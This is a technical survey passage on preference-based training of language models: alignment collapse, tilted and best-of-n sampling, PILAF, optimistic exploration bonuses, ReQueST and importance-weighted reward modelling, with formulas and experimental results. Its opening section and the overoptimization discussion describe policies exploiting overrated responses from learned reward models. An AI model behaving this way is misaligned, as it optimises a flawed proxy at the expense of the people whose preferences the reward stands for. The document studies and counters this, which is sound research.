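A policy influences its future reward model through the responses it supplies for labelling, but standard training ignores this effect. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that ignoring it can trap training in a harmful cycle, the result of which they call alignment collapse. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining corrects some of those scores, but by then the policy is producing other overrated responses.

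Their analysis treats the reward model as a function of the policy, since each policy produces the data for the next fit. The gradient of the policy's reward then has two parts. One is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other, the steering term, measures how a change in the policy would alter the retrained reward model and thereby the policy's own future score. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, puts the steering term back. For a reward model trained on numerical scores, a simplified version replaces the learned reward r̂(y) with

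r̂(y) − c · [r̂(y) − r(y)],

where r(y) is the true reward and c is a positive number that is larger when the response's score is more sensitive to the reward model's parameters. Suppose one response has a learned reward of 5 and a true reward of 3, while another has 3.5 and 4. If c is 0.8 for both, the corrected scores are 3.4 and 3.9, so the better response comes out ahead.

In the exact steering term, the number in place of c can be negative, because it depends on how learning about one response changes the scores of all the others. When it is negative, the policy gains from producing overrated responses. The simplification removes this possibility, so the practical method is safer than maximizing future scores.

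The simplified formula also needs the true reward, which is unknown in practice. A second version estimates the error from how much the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update. If a response's score has just fallen, the method treats the response as overrated and lowers its score further.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using 500 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses and then trained on the one with the highest score. Another model judged the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to invite false answers. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat ordinary training in 63% of comparisons, but it used those preferences to score every candidate, which amounts to extra labels. The usable version, which lacks that access, won 55%, with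 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. A one-sided test gives p = 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057, so the evidence for this version is weak. Both comparisons are with another trained model, so they do not show that ordinary training had collapsed.

Collapse is clearer in the simulations, where the true reward is known. Ordinary training stayed far from the best policy when the reward model had two layers of 32 units and trained on only the latest 50 samples. Enlarging the layers to 256 units largely solved the problem. Keeping the latest 500 samples did not reliably help, but keeping every sample brought ordinary training close to the best policy. Under these conditions, collapse seems to result from combining an overly simple reward model with discarded data. Before adding a steering correction, a developer could therefore try enlarging the reward model and training it on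 all past labels, neither of which requires new labels.

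## Generating comparisons ahead of the policy

By the time labels on the current policy's behaviour are used in training, they describe a policy that training is about to change. When training includes a KL penalty, however, the formula introduced earlier gives the policy that training should produce from the current reward model. The learner can use this formula to generate comparisons suited to the next policy before training it.

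### The tilted policy

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty of strength β looks for the policy π with the highest value of

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Let the tilted policy be

π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π_tilt(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

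β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_tilt).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π_tilt and positive otherwise, so π_tilt is the best policy.

The table shows how far this can move a policy that has three possible responses.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Tilted, β = 0.5 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| Uncommon | 1 | 9% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
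| Rare | 2 | 1% | 25.9% | 83.7% |

The probability of the rarest response rises to 26% at β = 0.5 and to 84% at β = 0.25. But if both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, only about 2% of pairs contain it.

Drawing one response from each policy works much better than drawing both from the tilted policy. At β = 0.25, 83% of the mixed pairs would compare the rare response with a different one. If both responses came from the tilted policy, 97% of pairs would contain the rare response, but 70% would contain it twice, and comparing a response with itself provides no information.

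Posterior sampling also anticipates later policies, but the learner has to train each one. Tilting requires only scored responses from the reference policy.

### Best-of-n as a stand-in

Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, since the sum covers every possible response. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, is a substitute that takes far less compute.

In the example, the best of 30 responses is the rare one 26% of the time, the same as under the tilted policy at β = 0.5. But it is the common one only 4% of the time, compared with 43% under the tilted policy. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it treats a slightly worse response the same as a much worse one.

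Best-of-n sampling also can't approximate policies far from the one it samples. Its KL divergence from that policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for n = 8. In the language model experiments described below, trained policies ended between 12 and 35 nats from the reference, and reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n sampling from the current policy is therefore useful for anticipating the next short stretch of training, but sampling from the reference can't anticipate the whole run.

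### When the reward is wrong

The forecast depends exponentially on the learned reward, so overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 2.7 at β = 0.5 and by 7.4 at β = 0.25.

Suppose the reward model scores the rare response at 2, but its true reward is 0. Under the true rewards, its share at β = 0.25 would be 0.2%. Training on this reward model would still raise its share to 84%, as forecast. Comparisons sampled from the tilted policy would include the overrated response, so people could rank it lower before the policy learned to produce it.

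The opposite error is harder to correct. If the rare response is worth 2 but the reward model gives it 0, its forecast share is 0.2% and it will hardly ever appear in a comparison. These two errors correspond to the two terms of the regret bound. A forecast based on the current reward covers the behaviour of the policy that training will produce, but it can miss the behaviour of the best policy.

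### How well the formula predicts training

Real training may not reach the tilted policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a version of the formula for small changes in reward. Let Δr be the change in a response's reward when a developer edits the reward model, and let f be some feature of the response, such as its length or its number of headings. The average amount of the feature should then change by about

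κ · Cov(f, Δr).

The covariance is computed across the current policy's responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. κ equals 1/β at the tilted optimum, but early in training it depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

Suppose the policy writes the rare response 83.7% of the time at β = 0.25, and an edit raises that response's reward by 0.1. The covariance formula predicts a rise of 5.5 percentage points, and the exact tilt gives 4.8.

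Wang and colleagues made eight altered copies of a reward model. In each copy, they raised or lowered the rewards for headings and bold type, list markers, and closing summaries. In four of the copies, they also raised the reward for lists of resources. They left a ninth copy unchanged. They then continued training six policies, each with 1.7 billion parameters, against each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs in all. Before the runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy, scored them with all the reward models, and finalized their predictions.

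Two of the altered reward models made responses grow until many hit the length limit, so the main analysis covers the other six. After 200 steps, the covariance had correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was the same at every starting policy. It also explained 82% of the size of the changes in formatting and length. A method that used only how much the reward model rewarded each listed feature explained 50%, mainly because it missed changes in length. When the researchers replaced the reward model with three better ones, the covariance explained 66% without refitting.

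Predicting the distance was harder. With β = 0.005, the formula for the optimum gives κ = 200, but the fitted values were between 41 and 49. In separate runs with several values of β, the effect of raising the reward for formatting levelled off as if the KL penalty were β + 0.0065, which is more than twice the stated penalty when β = 0.005. In the three-response example, doubling β from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the rare response's share from 84% to 26%. A learner that uses the stated β may therefore generate comparisons for a policy that training will not reach. A fixed correction to β would not always work, because runs with lower rewards showed no such extra penalty.

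Forecasts of quality also went out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues used the covariance to rank the edits by their effect on the gap between the learned reward and a gold reward. The rank correlation with the observed order was 0.94 over steps 20 to 30 but −0.77 over steps 160 to 200, although the order held for the three real replacements. They recommend recalculating the covariance at a later checkpoint, and the same reasoning applies to a forecast used to generate comparisons.

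A learner could also use the covariance to score queries, by refitting the reward model for each possible answer and calculating how the policy would change. This would be a less compute-intensive form of the expected policy divergence described earlier. Wang and colleagues did not use the covariance this way.

### Pairing a tilted response with a reference response

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse the pairing that worked well in the three-response example. In each round, the learner draws one response from the tilted policy for its current reward estimate and one from the reference policy. It gets a preference between them, refits the reward estimate and recomputes the tilted policy. If the true reward is among a finite set of candidates, total regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T, even though the learner never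 seeks out uncertain responses.

The KL penalty makes this possible. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilted policy gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. An underrated response can become rare, but its probability stays above zero, so the learner eventually gets labels on it.

"Eventually" may mean a long time, because the regret bound contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but 22,000 at β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at β = 1 with six possible responses, and the method's regret was only slightly higher than that of methods that seek out uncertainty. These simulations are weak evidence about smaller values of β, where exploration is harder.

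### PILAF

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, tilt the current policy instead of the reference, and they tilt it in both directions. Their method is designed for direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO treats the current policy π_θ as the tilted policy for some reward, and solving the tilt formula for that reward gives

r_θ(x, y) = β log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)],

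up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. A response has a high implied reward if training has made it much more likely. The method uses this reward to build two variants of the current policy:

π⁺(y | x) ∝ π_θ(y | x) · exp(r_θ(x, y))

π⁻(y | x) ∝ π_θ(y | x) · exp(−r_θ(x, y)).

For half of the prompts, both responses come from π_θ, and for the other half, one comes from π⁺ and one from π⁻. A judge picks the better response in each pair, and the learner updates the policy with the usual DPO loss.

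Language models write one token at a time, so the method applies the tilt to each token. The logits are the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. With h_θ for the current model's logits and h_ref for the reference model's, the two variants use

π⁺: softmax((1 + β)h_θ − βh_ref)

π⁻: softmax((1 − β)h_θ + βh_ref).

This assumes that the link between policy and reward also holds for unfinished responses. Generating a tilted response requires running both models, so a PILAF pair takes on average 1.5 times as much compute to generate as an ordinary pair. The number of labels is the same.

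π⁺ is only a short step ahead of the current policy, π_θ. Suppose β is 0.1 and a token has a probability of 0.5 under π_θ and 0.1 under the reference. If training has scaled down all the other tokens by the same factor, π⁺ gives the token a probability of about 0.55 and π⁻ about 0.45. Since π_θ is optimal for its implied reward at β = 0.1, π⁺ would be optimal for the same reward at β = 0.091, and π⁻ at β = 0.111.

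Small changes to each token add up over a whole response. If two responses differ by 1 in implied reward, π⁺ multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by 2.7. In the three-response example, suppose the current policy is the one for β = 0.25. Two draws from that policy differ 28% of the time, while a draw from π⁺ and a draw from π⁻ differ 42% of the time.

### Why PILAF uses this mixture

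The mixture corrects a mismatch between the DPO loss and the true objective. Write J for the true reward minus the KL penalty, and let d and d* be the implied and true reward differences between two responses. The gradient of J depends on the error d* − d. The gradient of the DPO loss depends on σ(d*) − σ(d), where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. When the error is small,

σ(d*) − σ(d) ≈ σ′(d) · (d* − d),

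where σ′(d) is the slope of the curve. The slope is 0.25 at d = 0 and 0.105 at d = 2, so the loss gives less weight to an error on a lopsided pair than J does.

The exact version of the method, T-PILAF, removes this factor by choosing lopsided pairs more often. Let Z⁺ and Z⁻ be the sums that normalize π⁺ and π⁻. T-PILAF uses the tilted policies with probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻) instead of one half. The chance of drawing a given pair is then proportional to

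π_θ(y₁) · π_θ(y₂) · (2 + e^d + e^(−d)),

and the last factor is exactly 1/σ′(d). Compared with ordinary sampling, the method draws a pair with d = 2 about 2.4 times as often, relative to a pair with d = 0, and this cancels the difference in slope. After weighting the prompts appropriately, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss L is

∇L(θ) = −(β/Z̄) · ∇J(π_θ) + T₂,

where Z̄ is a positive constant and T₂ is a second-order error. A step that reduces the loss is therefore, to first order, a step that increases J.

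They also prove two results about estimation error. As the number of labels n grows, √n(θ̂ − θ*) becomes normally distributed, with a covariance of at most a constant times Σ⁻¹, where

Σ = E_x[Cov(∇r*(x, y) | x)]

and y comes from the best policy. The curvature of J at the best policy is

∇²J(π*) = −Σ/β.

The labels therefore make the estimate most precise in the directions where an error would reduce J the most. With d_θ parameters, the loss in J is of order d_θ/n.

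These results require Bradley-Terry preferences and a true reward that the model can represent exactly. The first theorem is accurate only if the implied reward is already roughly right. For a pair with d = 0 and d* = 3, the linear approximation gives 0.75, while the true value is 0.45. The formula for Σ also uses responses from the best policy, so the sampling policy must already be close to the best one.

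Matching precision to cost does not always minimize the loss, although the paper calls the method optimal. Suppose errors in one reward weight cost 100 times as much as errors in another, and a designer can divide 1,000 labels freely between the two. Matching precision to cost means dividing the labels 100 to 1, which gives an expected loss of 100/990 + 1/10, or about 0.20. Dividing them 10 to 1 reduces the loss to 0.12.

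The practical method also replaces Z⁺ and Z⁻ with 1. The product of their true values is never below 1, so T-PILAF would use the tilted policies at least half the time. If implied rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it would use them 73% of the time.

### What PILAF achieved

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data and β = 0.1. Skywork, a reward model of the same size, labeled only pairwise comparisons during training, but it also scored the trained policies.

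In the iterative test, the learner collected all the labels for a round before training on them. The comparison covers the second round because, at the start of the first, the current policy equals the reference and PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling. In the online test, the learner collected new labels at every training step. The best-of-8 baseline compared the responses with the highest and lowest implied reward among eight. The hybrid baseline compared a current response with a reference response and used a modified loss.

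| Sampling method | Reward (iterative) | KL | J | Reward (online) | KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF had the best objective value (J) in both tests. Most of its advantage over ordinary sampling came from staying closer to the reference policy. In the iterative test, higher reward accounted for 0.36 of the 1.38 improvement in J, and lower KL divergence accounted for the rest. In the online test, reward accounted for 0.08 of the 0.69 improvement. The hybrid method's online score seems to be wrong, since its reward and KL divergence imply −8.07, but PILAF would still be ahead with that score.

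In the iterative test, PILAF reached the baselines' final reward with about 40% less training and fewer labels. Another test started from a policy that had overfitted to old data. With ordinary sampling, the policy moved quickly away from the reference policy while its gains in reward shrank. Training with PILAF ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL divergence from the reference.

These are useful gains from a small change in sampling. But the same model supplied the labels and the final scores, so the tests don't measure whether people would prefer the PILAF policy. The table also reports no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

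### Optimistic bonuses

PILAF and greedy sampling rely on the current reward estimate, so they are slow to find good responses that it underrates. Optimistic methods raise the estimated reward of responses that might be good.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out one such method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). In each round, the learner draws two responses from the current policy, asks which is better and fits a reward by minimizing

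(loss on all labels) − α · J*(r).

Here J*(r) is the highest penalized return that any policy could achieve under r, minus the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. Among rewards that fit the labels about equally well, the method favours one with a large J*(r). The learner then trains a policy on that reward.

The calibration term is essential. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that without it, under the usual KL penalty, the bonus has no effect on the policy. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt increases the bonus by 10 but changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. With the calibration term, the bonus equals

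−β · E[log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y))],

where y comes from the calibration policy and π_r is the tilted policy for r. It therefore pushes probability away from the calibration policy's responses and towards everything else.

Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that favour responses the reference policy rarely writes. One bonus is the negative of the average probability that the new policy gives to the reference policy's responses. They apply it only to responses that lost their comparisons, so that it doesn't lower the probability of the winners.

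The experiments used three rounds of training, with a reward model as judge. Against the starting model, ordinary DPO won 78.4% of comparisons on a Mistral model and 73.1% on a Llama model. Training with the new bonuses raised this to 79.7–81.0% on Mistral and 74.3–75.0% on Llama. Earlier optimistic methods ranged from slightly worse than DPO to slightly better. The new bonuses hardly changed the variety of words in the responses.

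The gains were larger when good responses were rare. Li and colleagues selected 12,000 mathematics problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts and used a program to check the answers. After training, they gave each model 16 attempts at every problem in three test sets. The average share of problems solved at least once was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with the new bonuses. Optimism should help when good responses are rare, although the labels here came from checking answers, not from preferences.

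### Optimistic methods that ask unhelpful questions

A bonus can steer the policy towards uncertain responses without producing comparisons that resolve the uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that this can happen with VPO.

Suppose response X is worth 1 and responses Y and Z are worth 0. The reference policy writes all three equally often, and the calibration policy writes X more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first comparison does not include X. The answer then gives some information about how Y compares with Z, but none about X. The optimistic fit gives X the lowest possible reward and Y or Z the highest, because those rewards imply the largest improvement over a calibration policy that mostly writes X. The next policy almost never writes X, so the next comparison is again between Y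 and Z.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying 0.5 or more below the best for 11,000 rounds. The number of rounds grows exponentially as β falls.

An obvious fix is to compare the current policy's response with one from the calibration policy. Li and Yan interpret two other optimistic methods, XPO and SELM, as using the reference policy as the calibration policy. But a poor reference causes a different problem. Suppose it nearly always writes X, which is now much worse than both Y and Z, and Y is better than Z by 2. Y and Z will almost always beat X, so the answers will not show which of them is better. The question about A in the earlier example fails for a similar reason, since its answer doesn't help the learner choose between its options. Here the proof guarantees only a small loss, of at least 0.01, with probability at least 1/64. The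 rarer Y and Z are under the reference, the more rounds this loss lasts.

This result is compatible with the guarantee for greedy sampling, which also compares with the reference, because the constant in that guarantee grows exponentially as β falls. When β is small, the guarantee therefore allows a very long period of poor performance.

Li and Yan instead compare a response from the previous policy with one from the current policy, and use the current policy for calibration when fitting the next reward. As the policies improve, the learner stops wasting labels on comparisons that the current policy easily wins against a weak one. In the example with the common, uncommon and rare responses, this is the productive pairing of a reference response with a tilted one, if the reference was the previous policy.

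They prove that regret over T rounds grows in proportion to

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by factors that grow only polynomially with the number of possible responses and the range of rewards. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 0.52, barely above the 0.5 of earlier bounds, which had exponentially large constants. But the theory covers only a single prompt with a list of responses, and a language model has so many possible responses that even a polynomial bound is too large to be useful. Li and Yan report no experiments. A developer could test the pairing cheaply, since it requires only keeping the previous checkpoint. A later section covers information-directed exploration, another way to seek out uncertainty, which researchers have tested on a larger scale.

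### Behaviour that no policy has produced

A robot's future behaviour is harder to forecast, because each action changes which states it can reach. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, therefore learn a model of the environment first and use it to generate imaginary trajectories. Their method, ReQueST, has four steps:

1. Collect trajectories without any labels, for example by acting at random, and train a model that predicts the next state and how likely a trajectory is.
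2. Construct trajectories that score highly on an acquisition function.
3. Ask a person to label each transition in them as good, neutral or unsafe, and update an ensemble of reward models.
4. When the reward model is good enough, use it to plan the robot's actions.

The labels are categories instead of comparisons, though the same trajectories could also form pairs. For each constructed trajectory τ, the method maximizes

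J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is the acquisition function and p is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model. There are four acquisition functions: disagreement among the reward models, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and difference from earlier queries.

Maximizing predicted reward forecasts what an optimized policy would do. The resulting trajectory is the most likely one under a distribution proportional to p(τ) · exp(R̂(τ)/λ), where R̂ is the predicted total reward. This is the tilt formula with λ in place of β. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, a person can correct the model before the robot tries that behaviour.

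In one experiment, a point had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started near the goal during training but near the trap in the final test. Queries from a policy trained on the current reward never led to a successful run in the final test, because that policy had no incentive to go near the trap. The resulting agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time, while ReQueST's agent never entered it. Reddy and colleagues designed this experiment to show the advantage of imaginary behaviour, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about other tasks.

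In a fairer comparison, the baseline used the same generative model but drew its queries at random. ReQueST still did clearly better on a car-racing game and learned faster in the navigation task and in recognizing handwritten digits. Its method of choosing queries therefore improved results beyond what generating new states achieved alone.

The best balance between realism and information varied by task. In the navigation task, allowing impossible trajectories, such as jumps across the map, was critical. In car racing, trajectories that obeyed the learned model worked best. Programs provided all the labels, and they can label any state. People might not understand an unrealistic clip, so λ would probably have to be higher with human judges.

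### Exploring near preferred behaviour

Another approach is to change where the policy goes while it trains, so that real trajectories supply better queries. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, add a bonus to the learned reward that depends on

(density of states in the preference data) / (density of states visited).

The bonus is largest where people have preferred the behaviour but the robot has seldom been. It shrinks over time, so the learned reward eventually determines the policy. SENIOR also selects its own queries by finding pairs of segments in which the robot's hand moves a lot and keeping the pairs in which it moves in different directions.

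On six simulated robot-arm tasks, adding both parts to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. A bonus for visiting states with uncertain rewards raised it only to 60%, and QPA, which draws its queries from recent behaviour, reached 53%. With a stronger base method, SENIOR reached 97%, against 54% for that method alone. Each part helped on its own, and the combination learned fastest. On a physical robot, SENIOR's best policy opened a door in 85% of 20 trials, while the best policy from any other method succeeded in 55%.

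Ni and colleagues argue that clear motion makes pairs easier for people to judge. That cannot explain the results in simulation, where a program answered every query correctly in the main tests. A more likely reason is that segments with motion contain more information about the task than segments where the robot stands still.

The bonus can guide the robot back to promising behaviour that it has neglected, but not to good behaviour that no query has shown. In the example with events A, B and C, suppose the current policy always goes to C and nobody has labelled anything near B. The density of preferred states near B is then almost zero, and so is the bonus for going there. ReQueST could still generate a query about B if its model of the environment includes B.

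## Reweighting labels towards the later policy

A developer who has already spent the labelling budget can still give more weight to the labels on behaviour that the later policy will show more often. If some of the budget remains, the same weights can help decide which queries to label next.

### The weight of a pair

Let q be the distribution that produced the data, p the target distribution and ℓ(z) the loss on example z. The average loss on the target is

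Σ p(z) · ℓ(z) = Σ q(z) · [p(z)/q(z)] · ℓ(z).

The right side is an average over the existing data, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight w(z) = p(z)/q(z).

In preference learning, an example consists of a prompt, two responses and an answer. Its probability is the frequency of the prompt, times the probability of each response, times the probability that a person gives that answer. Only the response probabilities depend on the policy. As Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show, everything else cancels, and the weight of a pair is the product of two ratios:

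w = [π_later(y₁ | x)/π_old(y₁ | x)] · [π_later(y₂ | x)/π_old(y₂ | x)].

For a robot, a segment's ratio also has to include the actions before it, because they determine whether the robot reaches the segment's starting state.

### How much information remains

Suppose one kind of response makes up 90% of the data but will make up 20% of later behaviour, while another makes up 10% of the data but will make up 80% of later behaviour. Their weights are 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 and 0.8/0.1 = 8.

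When a few examples have large weights, a weighted average depends mostly on them. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Here the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.9 × 0.22² + 0.1 × 8² = 6.44, so a hundred single responses give about the same precision as 15 equally weighted ones.

A pair's weight is the product of its two responses' ratios, so the average squared weight is 6.44², or 41.5, and 100 pairs carry about as much information as 2.4 equally weighted pairs. On average, 81 of the 100 pairs contain two common responses and weigh 0.05 each, 18 contain one common and one uncommon response and weigh 1.8 each, and one contains two uncommon responses and weighs 64, which is 64% of the total weight.

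The target can also be pairs of one later response and one old response, instead of two later responses. The weight is then the average of the two ratios instead of their product, and a hundred pairs are worth about 27. Mixed pairs were also the better choice in the previous section's examples.

Real responses are much harder to reweight than these two categories. If a response has 50 tokens and each has become 10% more likely, its ratio is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A pair of such responses has a weight of about 14,000.

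### Softer weights

There are three common ways to keep weights under control. Flattened weights raise the ratio to a power η between 0 and 1. Clipped weights replace any ratio above a limit with the limit. Mixture weights divide by a blend of the two distributions,

p/(αq + (1 − α)p),

so they can never exceed 1/(1 − α). The table applies each rule to the individual responses in the example. The third column shows what share of the weighted data consists of the uncommon kind, which should be 80%.

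| Rule | Weights | Share of uncommon responses | Effective size of 100 responses | Effective size of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 and 1 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Full weights | 0.22 and 8 | 80% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 0.47 and 2.8 | 40% | 50 | 25 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.22 and 2 | 50% | 36 | 13 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 0.36 and 1.8 | 35% | 59 | 34 |

Every softer rule gains precision by fitting the reward model to behaviour between the old policy's and the later policy's. Flattening shrinks all the differences between weights. Clipping reduces the weight only of responses that have become much more common, which are the ones most typical of the later policy. Mixture weights do this too, but without a sharp cutoff.

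### When weighting helps

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied this trade-off in 2000. If the model can represent the truth, ordinary and weighted fitting both approach the right answer, and weighting only makes the estimate noisier. If the model is misspecified, the best fit depends on where the data lie. In that case, weighting by p/q gives the best predictions on the target when there is enough data. With less data, a flattened weight can be better than either full weighting or none.

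The earlier model, which scores responses only by length, had a fitted slope of +0.78 because 90% of its labels compared 100 with 200 words and only 10% compared 200 with 300. If 80% of later comparisons will be between 200 and 300 words, weighting the first group of labels by 0.22 and the second by 8 changes the slope to −0.57. Training would then shorten responses instead of lengthening them further. The new slope is wrong for comparisons between 100 and 200 words, so the weights have to change again once the policy returns to those lengths.

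Weighting is worthwhile only when there are enough labels. Suppose that, because the model is misspecified, ordinary fitting gives a slope that is off by 0.1 on the target. Suppose also that answers are close to evenly split, so the slope's variance is about 4/n for n unweighted comparisons. Weighting removes the squared bias of 0.01 but multiplies the variance by 6.44, so it reduces the total error only if there are more than about 2,200 comparisons.

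### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann and colleagues interpret overoptimization as a case of Shimodaira's problem. Let θ° be the reward parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from the original policy, and θ* those with the lowest average loss on pairs from the current policy. As labels accumulate, ordinary fitting approaches θ°, but the policy update should use θ*. The two are generally equal only at the start of training. The estimate is therefore inconsistent, meaning that it does not approach θ* even with unlimited data, and the policy gradient is generally inconsistent too. The argument assumes that no parameters reproduce the true reward, because any that did would have the lowest loss for both policies.

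With importance weights, the fit approaches θ*. If no weight exceeds W and no pair's loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss on the current policy's pairs is at most

4W · R_N + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ)/N),

where N is the number of labelled pairs and R_N measures how flexible the reward model is. Both terms are proportional to W. In the example with weights of 0.22 and 8, W is 64 for pairs, so keeping the second term as small as it would be without weights takes 64², or about 4,100, times as many labels. That is far more pessimistic than the effective sample size, which suggests 41.5 times as many. The proof also treats the policy as fixed in advance, whereas in practice its training depends on the same labels.

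Their method, OCRM, works in stages:

1. Generate pairs with the original policy, collect labels and fit a reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it on 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Calculate each old pair's weight under the new policy, and fit a new reward model to the same labels.
4. Continue training the policy, now with a KL penalty for moving away from where the previous stage ended. Reset the optimizer and the value network, which predicts rewards during training.
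5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

In theory, the reward model should change after every policy update, but that would take far too much computation. In tests, retraining it more often made results worse, possibly because the new value network is inaccurate at first.

The first test was a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. Ordinary training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. With full importance weights, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages. The theory predicts a benefit in this situation because the reward model is too simple to fit the true reward everywhere.

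### Two other ways to reuse old labels

Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to DPO. It multiplies the loss for each labelled pair by π(y₁) · π(y₂), where π is the current policy. If we sampled pairs from that policy and kept only those that already have a label, each pair would appear in proportion to this product.

Ackermann and colleagues object that this leaves out the denominators. In the example, the weights would be 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.22 and 8, and uncommon responses would make up only 31% of the weighted data. Weights without the denominators are correct only if the old policy wrote every response equally often. They are still a reasonable heuristic when nobody knows the old policy's probabilities, as with public datasets that mix responses from many models.

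The probability of a whole response is tiny and varies widely, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They also divide each token's probability by Σ_v π(v)², the average probability of a token sampled at that point. If the policy splits its probability evenly among ten tokens, each has a probability of 0.1 but an adjusted weight of 1, because all ten are typical of the policy. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has the remaining 0.1, the less likely token gets a weight of only 0.12.

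On AlpacaEval 2, WPO raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for a Llama model. Both models were trained on 63,000 comparisons of other models' responses, and the results are averages of five runs. Without the adjustment for typical tokens, the Mistral model reached 22.0%. Weighting by the losing response alone worked about as well as weighting by both, but weighting by the winner alone was usually worse than DPO. One explanation is that lowering the probability of a bad response accomplishes little if the policy would never write it, while a good response that the policy would rarely write can teach it something new. Weighting by the winner reduces the influence of those good responses.

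*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) adds guessed labels for the trained policy's responses instead of reweighting the existing human labels. Its method, RLP, samples ten responses to each prompt from the trained policy and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, its highest-scoring response becomes the winner and a random response from another group becomes the loser. RLP adds these pairs to the human labels, retrains the reward model and trains the policy again from the start. A second version, RLP-UML, creates no labels and only trains the reward model to represent the policy's responses consistently.

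With human labels and human judges, the version with guessed labels won 57.4% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, compared with 55.1% for ordinary training. But the guessed labels agreed with a simulated annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The guessed winners also averaged 510 characters, compared with 449 for the losers. If the policy has learned to write a bad answer consistently, this method will label that answer the winner.

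### What the comparisons show

Ackermann and colleagues compared the three methods on summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot requests, using Pythia and Qwen models. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to supply the labels and evaluate the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against the dataset's reference response. "Ordinary RL" means training once against a fixed reward model.

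| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| WPO | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| Ordinary RL | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| RLP, guessed labels | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
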